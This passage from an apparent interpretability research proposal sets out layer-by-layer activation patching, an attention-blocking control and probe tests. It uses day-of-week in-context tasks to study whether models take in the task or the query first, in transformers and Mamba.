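The main experiment would patch the final token's whole hidden state from one prompt into another at every layer. The source prompt demonstrates "next day" and ends with Monday, so its answer is Tuesday. The receiving prompt demonstrates "previous day" and ends with Friday, so its normal answer is Thursday. After patching, an answer of Saturday would suggest that the inserted state supplied the task, Sunday would suggest that it supplied the input day, and Tuesday would suggest that it supplied both or the answer itself.

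| Answer after the patch | What the inserted state supplied |
|---|---|
| Thursday | Nothing that the later layers used |
| Saturday | The task |
| Sunday | The query |
| Tuesday | Both the task and the query, or the finished answer |

The two-phase account predicts that the answer will be mostly Thursday at early layers, Saturday at middle layers and Tuesday at late layers. If the model instead retrieves only what its query needs, or improves its answer gradually, the answer should change from Thursday to Tuesday with few Saturdays in between. Sunday at several consecutive layers would mean that the final token takes in the query before it has the task. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks, where an uppercase vector usually overrode next-letter demonstrations, resembles this test at a single layer, but recording all four answers at every layer would show the order in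 which these steps occur.

The experiment should be run twice, once with later layers able to attend to the receiving prompt's demonstrations and once with that attention blocked. If a middle-layer state produces "Saturday" only when the attention is blocked, the state is sufficient for the task, but the later layers normally still use the demonstrations.

A probe could then help separate the two explanations for Tuesday. "Next day" with Monday and "previous day" with Wednesday have the same answer, so researchers could train an answer probe on two of the tasks and test it on the third. The probe should fail on the unseen task if it adds up clues from the task and the query, and succeed if it reads a finished answer. To test whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, researchers could swap only that direction and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

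The same prompts would suit Mamba, and the experiment could also replace the recurrent state of one layer at a time, just before the query. Counting how often the answer changes from Thursday to Saturday would show which layers' states supply information about the task.
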